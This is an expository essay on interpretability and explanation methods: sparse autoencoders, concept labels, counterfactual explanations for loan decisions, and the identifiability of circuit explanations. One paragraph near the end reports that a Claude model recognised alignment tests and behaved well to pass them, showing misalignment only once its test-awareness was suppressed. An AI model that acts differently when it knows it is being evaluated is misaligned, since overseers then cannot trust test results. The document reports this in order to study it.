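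Language models usually name the features afterwards. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) describes how a researcher gives a language model some texts in which a feature is strongly active and some in which it isn't, and asks what the first group has in common. The answer might be "Byzantine Empire". To score that description, the researcher prompts a language model to find the concept in further texts and checks its answers against the feature's actual values. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) uses the named directions of an image model to build a concept bottleneck, so nobody has to choose the concepts in advance.

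Some SAE features can clearly affect outputs. Anthropic found one for the Golden Gate Bridge and turned it up, which made the chatbot bring the bridge into every response. This shows the effect of forcing the feature to be active, but not how much the feature contributes to an ordinary answer.

### Features in networks that had learned nothing

An SAE can get a good description score without having found concepts the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. They sampled 100 features from each SAE, had a language model describe them, and tested whether the descriptions predicted where the features were active. In many settings, particularly with the larger models, the scores for random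 and trained networks were similar. Scores were near chance only for a control that replaced each word with new random noise every time it appeared.

Their tentative explanation is that text already has the structure that SAEs are designed to find, since any one word or topic is rare, and that a random network preserves or even strengthens this structure. A feature that is active only on the word "bridge" is easy to describe whether or not the network has learned anything about bridges.

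Heap and colleagues found that SAE features from the random networks tended to respond to one or a few particular words at every depth, while those from trained networks responded to a wider range of words in later layers, as more abstract features should. They therefore don't conclude that SAEs find nothing in trained models. The standard scores did not reflect this difference between the two kinds of network.

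Later work has mostly cast doubt on the scores. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model unchanged but restricted the SAE's training, fixing some of its parts at random values or keeping them close to their starting values. The restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. In artificial data with 3,200 known features of varying frequency, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the features while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the data. The fourth recovered 43% of the features.

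Reproducibility may be a better sign than a high description score that a feature reflects something the model learned. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that features from a random network could get high description scores but did not reappear across training runs. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, often fewer than half of an SAE's features reappear when it is retrained from a different random start, though broader groups of related features are more stable. Even when a feature does reappear, researchers still have to change it and observe the output to show that the model uses it.

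### Performance on new data, and the replies

If SAE features matched a model's real concepts, classifiers built from a few of those features (SAE probes) should ignore irrelevant details and work well on unfamiliar data. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared SAE probes with ordinary probes on 113 classification tasks. The SAE probes gave no overall advantage, even when training data were scarce or had wrong labels. On eight tasks where the test data differed from the training data, for example by being in another language, they often did worse than plain logistic regression on the model's internal states.

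Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, got a similar result when they tried to detect harmful requests disguised by tricks absent from the training data. Ordinary probes were nearly perfect. A single SAE feature could not fit the training data, and about 20 features fitted it but did clearly worse on the new tricks. The team made basic SAE research a lower priority, but said it did not think SAEs were useless.

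Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) found more mixed results in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, where they looked for features that show whether a model can answer a question. Features chosen on one dataset transferred unevenly to others, but so did ordinary probes. The usual way of choosing features didn't find the good ones that existed for each dataset.

In the main reply, Peng and colleagues point out that these tests all start from a known concept, such as harmful intent, and measure how well a method detects it. An SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the original internal state, so a probe on the original should be expected to do better. They argue that SAEs are useful when nobody knows which concept to look for. A researcher studying what makes people click on headlines, for example, could use an SAE to find candidates such as "surprise".

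This explains the probing results well, and Smith and colleagues found that SAE features quickly exposed irrelevant formatting differences in their own data. But Kantamneni and colleagues got similar help with faulty datasets from simpler methods. The reply also works better for some discoveries than for others. A researcher can test a hypothesis about headlines on new headlines, whether or not the feature that suggested it would have turned up in a random network. If the discovery is that a lender's model uses a concept nobody had thought of, finding the same feature in a random network would seriously weaken the claim.

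Finding unnamed features may also not require an SAE. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that one common type of unit inside language models gives descriptions as sparse as an SAE's, and they used those units directly to trace how a model produces its output.

### How many concepts people can handle

People reportedly prefer concepts to heatmaps and examples, but an explanation made of concepts can still be too long to use. The unit-labelling method that Ramaswamy and colleagues examined draws on 1,197 concepts, and a well-known bottleneck model for birds uses 112. Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 crowdworkers to see how people cope with far fewer concepts.

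Each participant saw ten photographs and ticked the concepts they could see in each one. The interface turned the ticks into scores for four possible scenes, and the participant then guessed which scene the model had predicted. Another group saw ten example pictures for each scene instead of concepts.

| Explanation | Median time per photograph | Concepts present that people recognised | Correct guesses |
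|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | 11.6 seconds | – | 60.0% |

Even with eight concepts, people missed more than a quarter of those the dataset labelled as present. This bears on whether people understand the labels in the same way, because a participant who doesn't see the "pedestal" in a picture of a legislative chamber can't follow an explanation that depends on it. The test was also favourable, because Ramaswamy and colleagues used only photographs for which the explanation, given the correct concepts, pointed to the scene the model had predicted.

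When Ramaswamy and colleagues asked participants to trade simplicity against how often the explanation matched the model, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts and 6% chose 64. They recommend a limit of 32. That limit rests mainly on these preferences, since participants guessed correctly about as often with 8 concepts as with 32. Someone debugging a model might accept a longer list than a crowdworker would. The small advantage of concepts over example pictures is harder to dismiss. With 32 concepts, participants took four times as long as with example pictures and guessed correctly only 3.6 percentage points more often.

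## Counterfactuals as the explanation

The loan applicant still wanted to know what change would have led to approval, and a counterfactual explanation answers that question. Anyone who can run the model can check the explanation by trying the changed input, but they can't check a claim about influential records or hidden concepts in this way.

### Why this instead of that

Counterfactuals also suit the way people ask for explanations. Miller, whose survey drew on more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, reports that people usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another. Miller calls the event the "fact" and the alternative the "foil". A contrastive explanation cites the difference between them. People also expect to hear only one or two of an event's many causes, and biases affect which ones are selected.

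People often leave the foil, the alternative they have in mind, unstated. If someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door, "because she was hot" explains why she didn't leave it closed, but not why she didn't turn on the air conditioning, since the heat would explain either choice. Knowing the foil can also make the explanation much shorter. To explain why a program labelled a picture "beetle" instead of "spider", we only need to say that the animal has six legs. Without the contrast, the explanation would also have to cover its eyes, wings and lack of a stinger.

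A counterfactual explanation for a refused applicant assumes the obvious foil, which is approval. But the applicant may be asking why the lender refused them and approved a colleague, or why it approved them last year and not this year. Answering those questions means comparing two people or two dates. An attribution that uses the colleague as its reference input suits the first question better than a counterfactual does.

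### Finding the nearest approved applicant

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving people statements of this kind about automated decisions. In their example, a refused applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have been enough. To find such statements, they solve

min over x′, max over λ, of λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

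Here x is the original input, x′ is the changed input, f is the model, y′ is the desired score and d measures the distance between the two inputs. λ sets how much reaching the desired score matters relative to staying close to x. The user searches for the best x′ at one value of λ, then raises λ and searches again until the score is close enough to y′. Unlike in training, the model's weights stay fixed and the input changes.

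Wachter and colleagues suggest this distance:

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

The sum runs over the inputs, and MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of input k, the median distance between people's values for that input and the middle value. Dividing by it puts pounds and missed payments on a common scale. Summing absolute rather than squared differences tends to produce counterfactuals that change only a few inputs.

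The refused applicant, with I = 4 and M = 2, scored −1 and needed 0. Suppose that both deviations equal 1, so £10,000 of income counts as much as one missed payment. If only income changes, by an amount δ, the quantity to minimise is

λ(1 − δ)² + δ

When λ is above 0.5, this is smallest at δ = 1 − 1/(2λ). With λ = 1, the answer is an income of £45,000, which scores −0.5 and would still lead to a refusal. With λ = 50, it is £49,900. As λ grows, the answer approaches £50,000, which scores exactly 0.

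The applicant could also have got the loan with one missed payment instead of two, since 4 − 2 − 1 = 1. The lender can truthfully say that either an income of £50,000 or one fewer missed payment would have been enough. The first explanation is about income, although an attribution can show missed payments as the main reason, as it did when the reference was an applicant on £50,000 with no missed payments. The attribution and the counterfactual are both true of the model. The attribution divides up the difference between two applicants' scores, while the counterfactual describes a change big enough to reverse the decision, and a change in a minor factor can do that for someone who only just failed.

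Unless the search is restricted to whole numbers of missed payments, it will pick neither answer, because the nearest solution is 1.5 missed payments, at a distance of only 0.5. Wachter and colleagues had the same problem with a small network that predicted law students' grades from their earlier grades, their entrance exam scores and their race, coded as 0 or 1. Some of the first counterfactuals set race to 0.3 or −0.4. The researchers solved this by running the search once for each permitted value of race and keeping the closer result.

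The formula also penalises overshooting, so a score of 1 is as bad as a score of −1. For yes-or-no decisions, *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) gives a simpler version that finds the nearest input with a different decision.

### Which counterfactual to give

Under the simpler version, the two answers for the loan applicant are equally near, at a distance of 1. The tie depends on the assumed spread of incomes among the lender's customers:

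| Median absolute deviation of income | Distance to an income of £50,000 | Distance to one missed payment | Nearest counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| £5,000 | 2 | 1 | One missed payment fewer |
| £10,000 | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| £20,000 | 0.5 | 1 | Higher income |

Two lenders with identical formulas but different customers could therefore give the same applicant different explanations. Barocas and colleagues call this kind of scaling somewhat arbitrary from the applicant's point of view. They would rather measure distance by how much money, effort or time a change takes. But that varies from person to person, and a lender could learn it only by asking about people's health, families and plans, which Barocas and colleagues regard as a privacy disaster.

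Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several different counterfactuals, which the method can find by starting the search from different random points. The applicant can then pick whichever suits them. But each counterfactual reveals part of the model. Someone who learns that the lender requires an income of £50,000 after two missed payments and £30,000 after one can work out its whole rule, I ≥ 2M + 1. A model with hundreds of inputs would take far more counterfactuals to reconstruct, but Barocas and colleagues expect firms to resist any scheme that might eventually expose their models.

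A lender that gives only one counterfactual may not choose the one that best serves the applicant. Barocas and colleagues point out that lenders also set interest rates. One change might qualify an applicant for an expensive loan and a different change for a cheap one. If the lender describes only the first, the applicant might never find out that a better rate was available. A counterfactual can also mislead by leaving out what has to stay the same. An applicant told only that they need a higher income may move to a better-paid job and still not qualify, because the model also counts time with the current employer.

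### Things that nobody can change

The counterfactual "if you had missed one payment fewer" may help the applicant contest the decision, even though it is useless as advice because they cannot go back and make the payment. If the lender recorded the second missed payment by mistake, correcting the record would reverse the refusal. This use is one of Wachter and colleagues' reasons for letting each input vary separately, since an error in one field need not come with an error in another.

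Counterfactuals that change a fixed characteristic can also be evidence of discrimination. Wachter and colleagues give final counterfactuals for five law students. For the two black students, the nearest input with an average predicted grade differed in both exam score and race, which shows that the network's predictions for them depended on race. For the three white students, only the exam score changed. Race may still have affected their predictions, because a counterfactual describes only some of the things a decision depends on.

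This makes it risky to remove unchangeable characteristics from the search, as a lender might do to make its explanations more useful. Barocas and colleagues warn that people could believe they were refused for reasons under their control when the decision depended largely on race.

### Explanation and advice

Even when every suggested change is possible, a counterfactual says where the applicant needs to be and not how to get there. In an example from Karimi and colleagues, a lender approves a loan if

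salary + 5 × savings ≥ $225,000

An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 has a total of $75,000 + 5 × $25,000 = $200,000, which is below the required $225,000. The nearest counterfactuals are a salary of $100,000 or savings of $30,000. But if people in this applicant's position save 30% of what they earn, a $10,000 rise would also add $3,000 to their savings, and $85,000 + 5 × $28,000 is exactly $225,000. Anyone who took the salary counterfactual as advice would aim for a rise two and a half times as large as they needed.

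Connections between inputs can also make the advice fail. A farming team might learn that a higher rice field would have given a better predicted yield, but higher fields are colder, and the cold could cancel the benefit. Karimi and colleagues therefore search for the action that takes the least effort instead of the nearest input, and use a causal model to predict what else each action would change. In German credit data, the nearest counterfactual for one 32-year-old man changed his age to 38, whereas the action that took the least effort was to wait one year and borrow $800 less. Among 50 people refused credit, acting on ordinary counterfactuals took on average 39% more effort with one type of model and 65% more with another. The causal model came from simple regressions and the measure of effort was crude, so the figures are only illustrative.

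Wachter and colleagues anticipated the objection that their counterfactuals ignore causes. They argued that accurate causal models are hard to build and harder to explain to the public, and that counterfactuals are useful without them. This is a fair defence of counterfactuals as explanations, because the model would have approved the changed input, but not as advice. Karimi and colleagues suggest that explanations that leave out causes would be better called "contrastive".

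Changing the model's output may also do nothing to improve the applicant's real position. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) distinguishes acceptance, where the decision changes, from improvement, where the outcome the model is meant to predict changes. In its example, a hospital uses a model to turn away visitors who probably have Covid. A visitor with a cough could get in by taking cough drops, but would be just as infectious. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of opening dummy credit card accounts to raise a credit score. If enough people do this, the score predicts repayment less well, the lender retrains its model, and the advice may stop working for people who are still following it.

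One remedy is for the law to treat a counterfactual as a promise, so that an applicant who makes the change gets the loan even if the model is different by then. Wachter and colleagues have argued for this, according to Barocas and colleagues. König and colleagues object that such a promise commits the lender to a wrong decision when the change brings no real improvement. They would recommend only actions that make the good outcome itself more likely, and an accurate model should still recognise that improvement after retraining. Choosing such actions requires causal knowledge that a lender may well lack.

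König and colleagues accept that advice of this kind is less faithful to the model. Someone contesting a decision needs to know what the model relied on, including anything foolish or unfair, while someone who wants to qualify next year needs to know what would make them a better borrower. The counterfactual about income might serve both if a higher income really does help with repayment, but the method doesn't guarantee that it will.

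### Small changes that expose a flaw

With images, the nearest counterfactual is often something no user would accept as a reason. Researchers had already found that changes barely visible to a person, called adversarial perturbations, can make a classifier give a picture a completely different label. Wachter and colleagues observe that finding one is the same problem as finding a counterfactual, given the right measure of distance. They suggest informally that the altered pictures fall slightly outside the range of real images, where the classifier behaves oddly.

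Such a change shows something true about how the classifier behaves, and an engineer testing its security would want to see it. But it doesn't tell a user what about the picture made the classifier assign one label rather than another. Wachter and colleagues conclude that x′ must be a possible input as well as a near one, and that counterfactuals for images will not be reliable explanations until researchers can better describe what real images are like. Tabular data has milder versions of the problem, such as an applicant with 1.5 missed payments. Restricting the search to realistic inputs, however, can hide the classifier's flaw from the engineer.

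### The legal right to an explanation

Wachter and colleagues wrote while lawyers were arguing about whether the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gave people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. The word "explanation" appears only in Recital 71, which is not binding. The binding articles require "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, and Wachter and colleagues read this as a general overview of the system rather than reasons for a particular decision. They also saw practical obstacles to any stronger right, because complex models are hard to explain to the public and companies want to protect trade secrets and stop people from gaming their systems.

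Counterfactuals seemed to avoid most of this. A company could generate them automatically for a model of any complexity without publishing the model, and the recipient would not need to understand how the model worked. Wachter and colleagues proposed that companies give them for all automated decisions, favourable or not, even where the law did not require it.

The law has since moved some way towards counterfactuals. In the Austrian mobile phone case of 2025, the EU's Court of Justice suggested telling the customer something close to one. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act provides a right to an explanation of decisions that rely on certain high-risk systems, including "the main elements of the decision taken". A single counterfactual might not cover all of those elements. If the lender told the applicant only about income, it would leave out the missed payments that took four points off their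 score.

### Language models that write their own counterfactuals

A user can ask a chatbot to write a counterfactual for its own answer. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested seven language models on three simple prediction tasks. In one, a model read a house's floor area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, and judged whether the price was above $1.5 million. There were only 1,600 possible houses, so they could ask the model about every one and find the true nearest counterfactual.

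When asked only for a change that would reverse the prediction, the models usually supplied one, but it was far larger than necessary. It therefore didn't show what smaller change would have been enough. OpenAI's o3 reversed the prediction every time, but on the house task its changes overshot the nearest counterfactual by an average of 42% of the greatest distance possible in the data. When asked for a house worth more than $1.5 million, it gave the largest house available in 46% of cases.

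When Mayne and colleagues asked for the smallest change that would reverse the prediction, the models overcorrected and often made changes that were too small. On a task about people's incomes, the average share of changes that reversed the prediction fell from 97% to 36%. Across all tasks and models, they found a nearest counterfactual about 15% of the time.

Poor arithmetic does not explain this, at least for the strongest model, since o3 was always right when it had to pick the closest of four houses. A check on one model suggests that unstable predictions do not explain it either. Mayne and colleagues also read 30 reasoning records from a DeepSeek model working on the house task. The model compared candidate changes carefully, but wrote as if some other model would be judging them and did not consider what it would predict itself. Instructing it to do so raised its success rate only from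 21% to 23%.

These models are old by late 2026, and newer ones may do better. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to expect this, although it also used older models. The researchers asked ten models of different sizes to edit film reviews and pairs of sentences. With each doubling in model size, the edits changed the model's own answer 12 percentage points more often. Mayne and colleagues had found no clear link between a model's general ability and its performance. The two results are compatible because Kalyvas and colleagues could not tell whether a smaller edit would have worked, since nobody can list every possible film review. They could measure how much of the original text an edit preserved.

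They also asked the models to identify the main reasons for an answer before editing the text. The edits became smaller and more often involved words that human annotators had marked as evidence, but they changed the model's answer less often. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, the explanations had become more plausible and less faithful. A developer who chose prompts by comparing the edits with human annotations would have picked the prompt that produced less faithful explanations.

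A user can catch counterfactuals that fail outright by giving the edited text to the same model in a new conversation, which does not include its earlier answer. If the answer changes, the counterfactual is true. To find out whether the edit is also close to the smallest that works, the user has to try smaller ones.

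## Matching the property explained to the purpose

A loan applicant, the engineer who maintains the lender's model and the regulator who supervises the lender can all ask why the model refused the loan. Each wants to use the answer for a different purpose, and that purpose largely determines which kind of explanation they need.

| Explanation | Question it answers | What varies | What stays fixed | Who can act on the answer |
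|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | How much did each input count towards this output? | The inputs, often between a reference and their real values | The trained model | Someone contesting a decision, or checking for an input that should not count |
| Influence | How would this prediction change without a given training example? | The training data, and so the parameters | The input and the training method | Whoever controls the training data |
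| Concept | Does the model encode or use a property that people can name? | An internal state, or nothing if a probe only reads it | The parameters | A developer who can change the model, or an auditor |
| Counterfactual | What change to the input would have changed the output? | The input | The trained model and the desired output | The person the decision affects |

The four overlap. Influence is a counterfactual about training data, since it measures what the model would have predicted without a given example. Many attributions are counterfactuals about inputs. Calculating Shapley values, for instance, involves running the model on applications that mix real and reference values. TCAV measures how an output would respond if an internal state changed.

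Attributions from a reference and counterfactual explanations both vary the input, but an attribution starts from a known change, while a counterfactual explanation searches for one.

### Stating the task

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found points in its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The analysis did not correct for the number of points it tested, and with enough tests some will match by chance. The paper argues that research on AI models has similar problems, partly because researchers often leave unclear what an explanation is supposed to get right.

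Its proposal is to treat an explanation as a small substitute model that answers questions about the large one. An explanatory task then has three parts:

- the queries, which are the questions the explanation should answer, and how much each one matters
- the admissible explanations, such as weighted sums of the inputs or groups of connected units
- the measure of error, which compares the explanation's answers with the model's real behaviour.

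The error of an explanation e is

L(e) = average over the queries q of D(true answer to q, answer from e)

where D is the chosen measure of error. The best explanation is the admissible one with the lowest L.

LIME's attributions fit this description well. The queries concern the scores of similar applicants, the admissible explanations are weighted sums, and the error is the squared difference from the model's score. For the lender that stops counting income above £60,000, LIME gave income a weight of 0 or 0.2 for an applicant on £70,000, depending on the range of incomes it sampled. Neither weight is wrong, because each gives the smallest error on its own set of queries. The weight of 0 leaves no error, but the weight of 0.2 leaves an error of 0.08, so no weighted sum can describe the model exactly over the wider range.

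For a concept such as financial strain, an accurate probe is a good explanation if the question is whether someone can tell from a network's internal states that an applicant is under strain. It doesn't explain how the score depends on strain, because the network might not use the information the probe reads. Testing the probe on a larger sample would not resolve this.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* concludes that a network has no single correct explanation, because the right kind of description depends on its purpose. But once someone fixes the queries, the explanations allowed and the measure of error, finding the best explanation is an objective problem about the network. This is why several attributions for the same refused applicant could disagree and all be correct.

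The framework doesn't stop anyone from choosing a task that favours the answer they want. A lender could allow only explanations that mention things applicants can change, and so never have to mention race. The paper's remedy is disclosure. If the lender has to report the restriction, readers can treat it as an assumption instead of a finding.

### When several explanations fit equally well

Fixing the task does not guarantee a single best explanation. If several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well, researchers call the problem non-identifiable.

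An example from the same paper can be adapted to a loan decision. Suppose a network refuses everyone who has missed a payment. Two internal units, A and B, each switch on when an applicant has missed a payment, and the network refuses if either is on. If the queries concern only the network's decisions on real applicants, an explanation that mentions only A fits perfectly, as does one that mentions only B or one that includes both. Preferring the simplest explanation makes things worse, because it rules out the true explanation, which includes both units, and gives no reason to choose between the other two.

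More queries solve this. If we force A on for an applicant with no missed payments, the network refuses, but anyone who thought that only B mattered would have predicted approval. Forcing B on refutes the A-only explanation in the same way, so only the explanation with both units remains. If at least one explanation answers every query perfectly, adding queries can only shrink the set of perfect explanations.

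Ordinary training can produce far more rival explanations than this. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, a function that gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They then tried every circuit in the network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They could read each circuit's units as logic gates in an average of 535.8 consistent ways, for a total of 45,543 explanations. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for parts of the network that matched the algorithms' intermediate steps, even under intervention. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

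Larger networks had more explanations. In the search that started from circuits, the median number of explanations rose from 38 with two units per layer to 910,000 with five, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number. Choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the set to one. These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might not carry over to large language models. But they think anyone who expects it to disappear should show why. They also found 3,209 working circuits in only the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s.

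Non-identifiability weakens, but does not refute, the claim that an explanation is right or wrong as a matter of fact. The facts rule out many explanations but may still leave thousands. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the remaining explanations instead of picking one, for example by saying that either of two units is enough. That is good advice for two units, but nobody could use a list of 45,543 explanations.

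How much it matters that two explanations differ depends on the kind of explanation. Two different counterfactuals for the same refusal can both be true, but if two accounts of how the network computes its refusals are incompatible, at most one can be correct.

### Comparing the model with random networks

Saliency maps and sparse autoencoders have both produced convincing results for networks with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this embarrassment into a test. A researcher applies a method to the trained network and scores the result, then does exactly the same with B copies that have random weights. If k of the copies score at least as well as the trained network, the p-value is

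p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

With 20 copies, none of which does as well, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. This is just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

One trial used probes to predict from BERT's internal states whether a film review was positive. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 random copies. Another trial predicted the locations of places from the internal states of Pythia, a small language model. The random copies in this trial kept the trained word representations that enter the first layer, and those alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. The trained model's last layers still predicted location clearly better than the random ones, so the later layers had added to what the word representations provided.

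Shuffling the labels tests whether a probe would find a pattern even in arbitrary labels, and comparison with a partly trained model can show when a pattern appeared. The paper calls ruling out such false discoveries a low bar, and more than one explanation can pass the test. In the example with two units, the A-only and B-only explanations fit equally well, so the test cannot distinguish between them.

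The comparison also matters only for claims about what a model has learned, and a counterfactual is not such a claim. A counterfactual calculated for a random network would be useless to a lender but still true of that network.

### Is there one true mechanism?

Mechanistic realists want more from an explanation than the best answer to a chosen set of queries. They hold that a network carries out a particular algorithm and that an explanation should describe it. This is hard to deny in one sense, because the network's arithmetic on a given input is definite. But realists need a description short enough to understand, and many short descriptions can fit the same network.

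The example with two units is encouraging for realists because the right interventions did reveal the true mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is therefore compatible with their view, but requires evidence that singles out one algorithm. Finding such evidence in a large network is an open problem, because some parts may back up others only in certain situations, and researchers don't know in advance which interventions would reveal these backups.

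Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team has stopped pursuing complete reverse-engineering. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the team writes that even near-complete reverse-engineering still feels far out of reach, though it cannot rule out success with more time and investment. It now chooses problems that matter for AI safety and measures its progress on concrete tasks.

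Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, want usefulness to become a standard for the field. They call research actionable if it leads people to make a decision outside interpretability research that they would not have made otherwise. They grade actionability by how precisely researchers specify the action and how well they test it. A remark that a finding "could inform safety research" does badly on both. Orgad and colleagues also want interpretability methods compared with other approaches, not only with one another. For example, steering a model by adjusting its internal features should work better than rewriting the prompt.

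The DeepMind team describes a case in which researchers learned that a test result was misleading without knowing the model's full mechanism. Anthropic's usual alignment tests found a misalignment rate of 0% in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from the model's internal states, the rate rose to about 8%.

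Usefulness is a good reason to choose one explanation task over another, but it can't replace checking whether the explanation is correct. A false but soothing reason for refusing a loan might reduce complaints to the lender. Even a real benefit may have another cause. If a lender studies an explanation, cleans its data and retrains the model, the model might have improved just as much if the lender had cleaned records at random. Orgad and colleagues guard against some of these problems by including faithfulness among their criteria. The purpose can determine which questions an explanation should answer, and experiments on the model can then show whether it answers them correctly.

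### The case for curiosity

A strict demand for usefulness would have excluded some research that later proved useful. Orgad and colleagues mention a 2021 study that described certain layers of language models as a kind of memory that stores values under keys. The study recommended no particular action, but other researchers later used the idea to edit what models had learned.

*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) makes the case with a story about Venetian glass. In 1600 the glassmakers of Murano were already making spectacles, which were plainly useful. Galileo then ground Murano glass into lenses for a telescope and showed the Venetian Senate ships up to fifty miles away, and the senators doubled his salary. He had no practical reason to turn the telescope to the sky, but when he did, he saw the moons of Jupiter. A reader objected that Galileo was hardly idle, since he had long been working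 on the great scientific questions of his time, and Bau agreed and added some of this background.

One famous success is little evidence of how often such research proves useful. The DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and believes that its progress was much slower than it could have been, because it measured how well the autoencoders reconstructed internal states instead of whether they helped with a task. The disagreement is narrower than it looks, though, since the team still allows for projects driven by curiosity, and Orgad and colleagues call exploratory work imperative. *The Dead Salmons* exempts exploratory work from the framework because its purpose is to generate hypotheses. That exemption should end when someone uses the result to tell an applicant or a regulator what a model does.

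### What a developer, an applicant and a regulator need

Zhou and Danks (2020), in *Different "Intelligibility" for Different Folks*, argue that a model's intelligibility, a term they use to cover interpretability and explainability, depends on a person's goals. Engineers want to change a system, so they need to know about its internal causes. Users, such as loan officers, need to know what the system is for and when it works. People affected by its decisions can change at most the inputs, and they need to know what difference other inputs would have made. A person's group depends on their goal rather than their job title, so an engineer who applies for a loan has the needs of an applicant.

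Someone affected by a decision can ignore much of the debate about mechanisms. Zhou and Danks give the example of a system that computes f(x, y) = x² − y². With x = 5 and y = 3, one program might calculate 25 − 9 and another (5 − 3) × (5 + 3). Both give 16, and someone who can choose only x and y doesn't need to know which program is running. Likewise, it doesn't matter to a refused loan applicant if thousands of circuits could explain the refusal, as long as the lender can truthfully say what would have changed it. An applicant who wants to contest the decision may prefer an attribution, which can reveal a factor that counted heavily against them.

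A developer who wants to change a model's behavior can't ignore its mechanism. Suppose the developer wants the network with units A and B to stop refusing people over a single missed payment. If they believe the A-only explanation, they will remove A and find that nothing changes, because B still triggers every refusal. When the fault is in the training data, influence is the natural property to explain. Orgad and colleagues cite robotics researchers who used influence functions to find harmful demonstrations and achieved state-of-the-art results with only 33% of the original training data.

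Zhou and Danks's scheme has no category for regulators, though it leaves room for more categories. Orgad and colleagues suggest that policymakers and auditors need summaries of the whole system. A regulator worried about sex discrimination could submit thousands of pairs of applications that differ only in sex and count how often the decision changes. This test applies counterfactuals to a whole population. It would miss discrimination through inputs related to sex, such as a history of part-time work. Evidence about concepts might help find such discrimination.

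It is much harder to show that a model contains no forbidden mechanism. A lender might present a circuit that reproduces the model's decisions without using information about race, but another circuit in the same model might use it. Orgad and colleagues describe this kind of verification as largely unsolved, even for models whose weights are public.

An explanation often has to serve several people at once. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, interviewed 22 practitioners from 20 companies and distinguished people who build models, people who try to break them and people who use them. They describe these groups negotiating interpretability with one another, partly to build trust within the organisation. Purpose narrows the choice of explanation, but people with different purposes may still have to agree on one, or test the candidate explanations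 on the people who will use them.

Zhou and Danks accept that, on their view, a false statement can sometimes make a system more intelligible. They have in mind simplifications that are wrong only about situations the person will never meet. Suppose a lender's model ignores missed payments for applicants earning more than £80,000. The statement "every missed payment lowers the score by two points" is then false of the model as a whole, but its errors don't affect the queries that matter to an applicant earning £40,000. The same statement would mislead a regulator, whose queries include applicants with higher incomes.

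### A language model's own explanation

Someone who uses a language model to assess loans can ask it for its reasons. Kalyvas and colleagues point out that such explanations are easy to obtain and often sound convincing. One reply can contain all four kinds of claim. "The missed payments counted most" is an attribution, and "My training data included many similar defaults" suggests influence. "This applicant is under financial strain" names a concept, and "I would have approved the loan if the applicant's income had been £50,000" is a counterfactual. Each claim needs its own check, and fluent wording is not evidence for any of them.

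Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether such explanations help anyone predict what a model will do. They asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to make yes-or-no judgments, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and to explain them. Five other language models then predicted each model's answer on a similar case that differed in at most two features. They did this once with the explanation and once without it. The measure was

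gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, an explanation that raises accuracy from 80% to 86% removes 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, so the gain is 30%.

The explanations helped for every model, with gains between 11% and 37%. People can learn from an explanation roughly which features matter without learning exactly where the decision changes, so this result can be consistent with the 2025 finding that language models are bad at naming the smallest change that would reverse their own predictions.

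Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The gain from the original explanations was only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points larger. They take this difference as evidence that models have some access to their own decision-making that outsiders lack. Its small size also means that most of the benefit came from information that another capable model could supply without that access.

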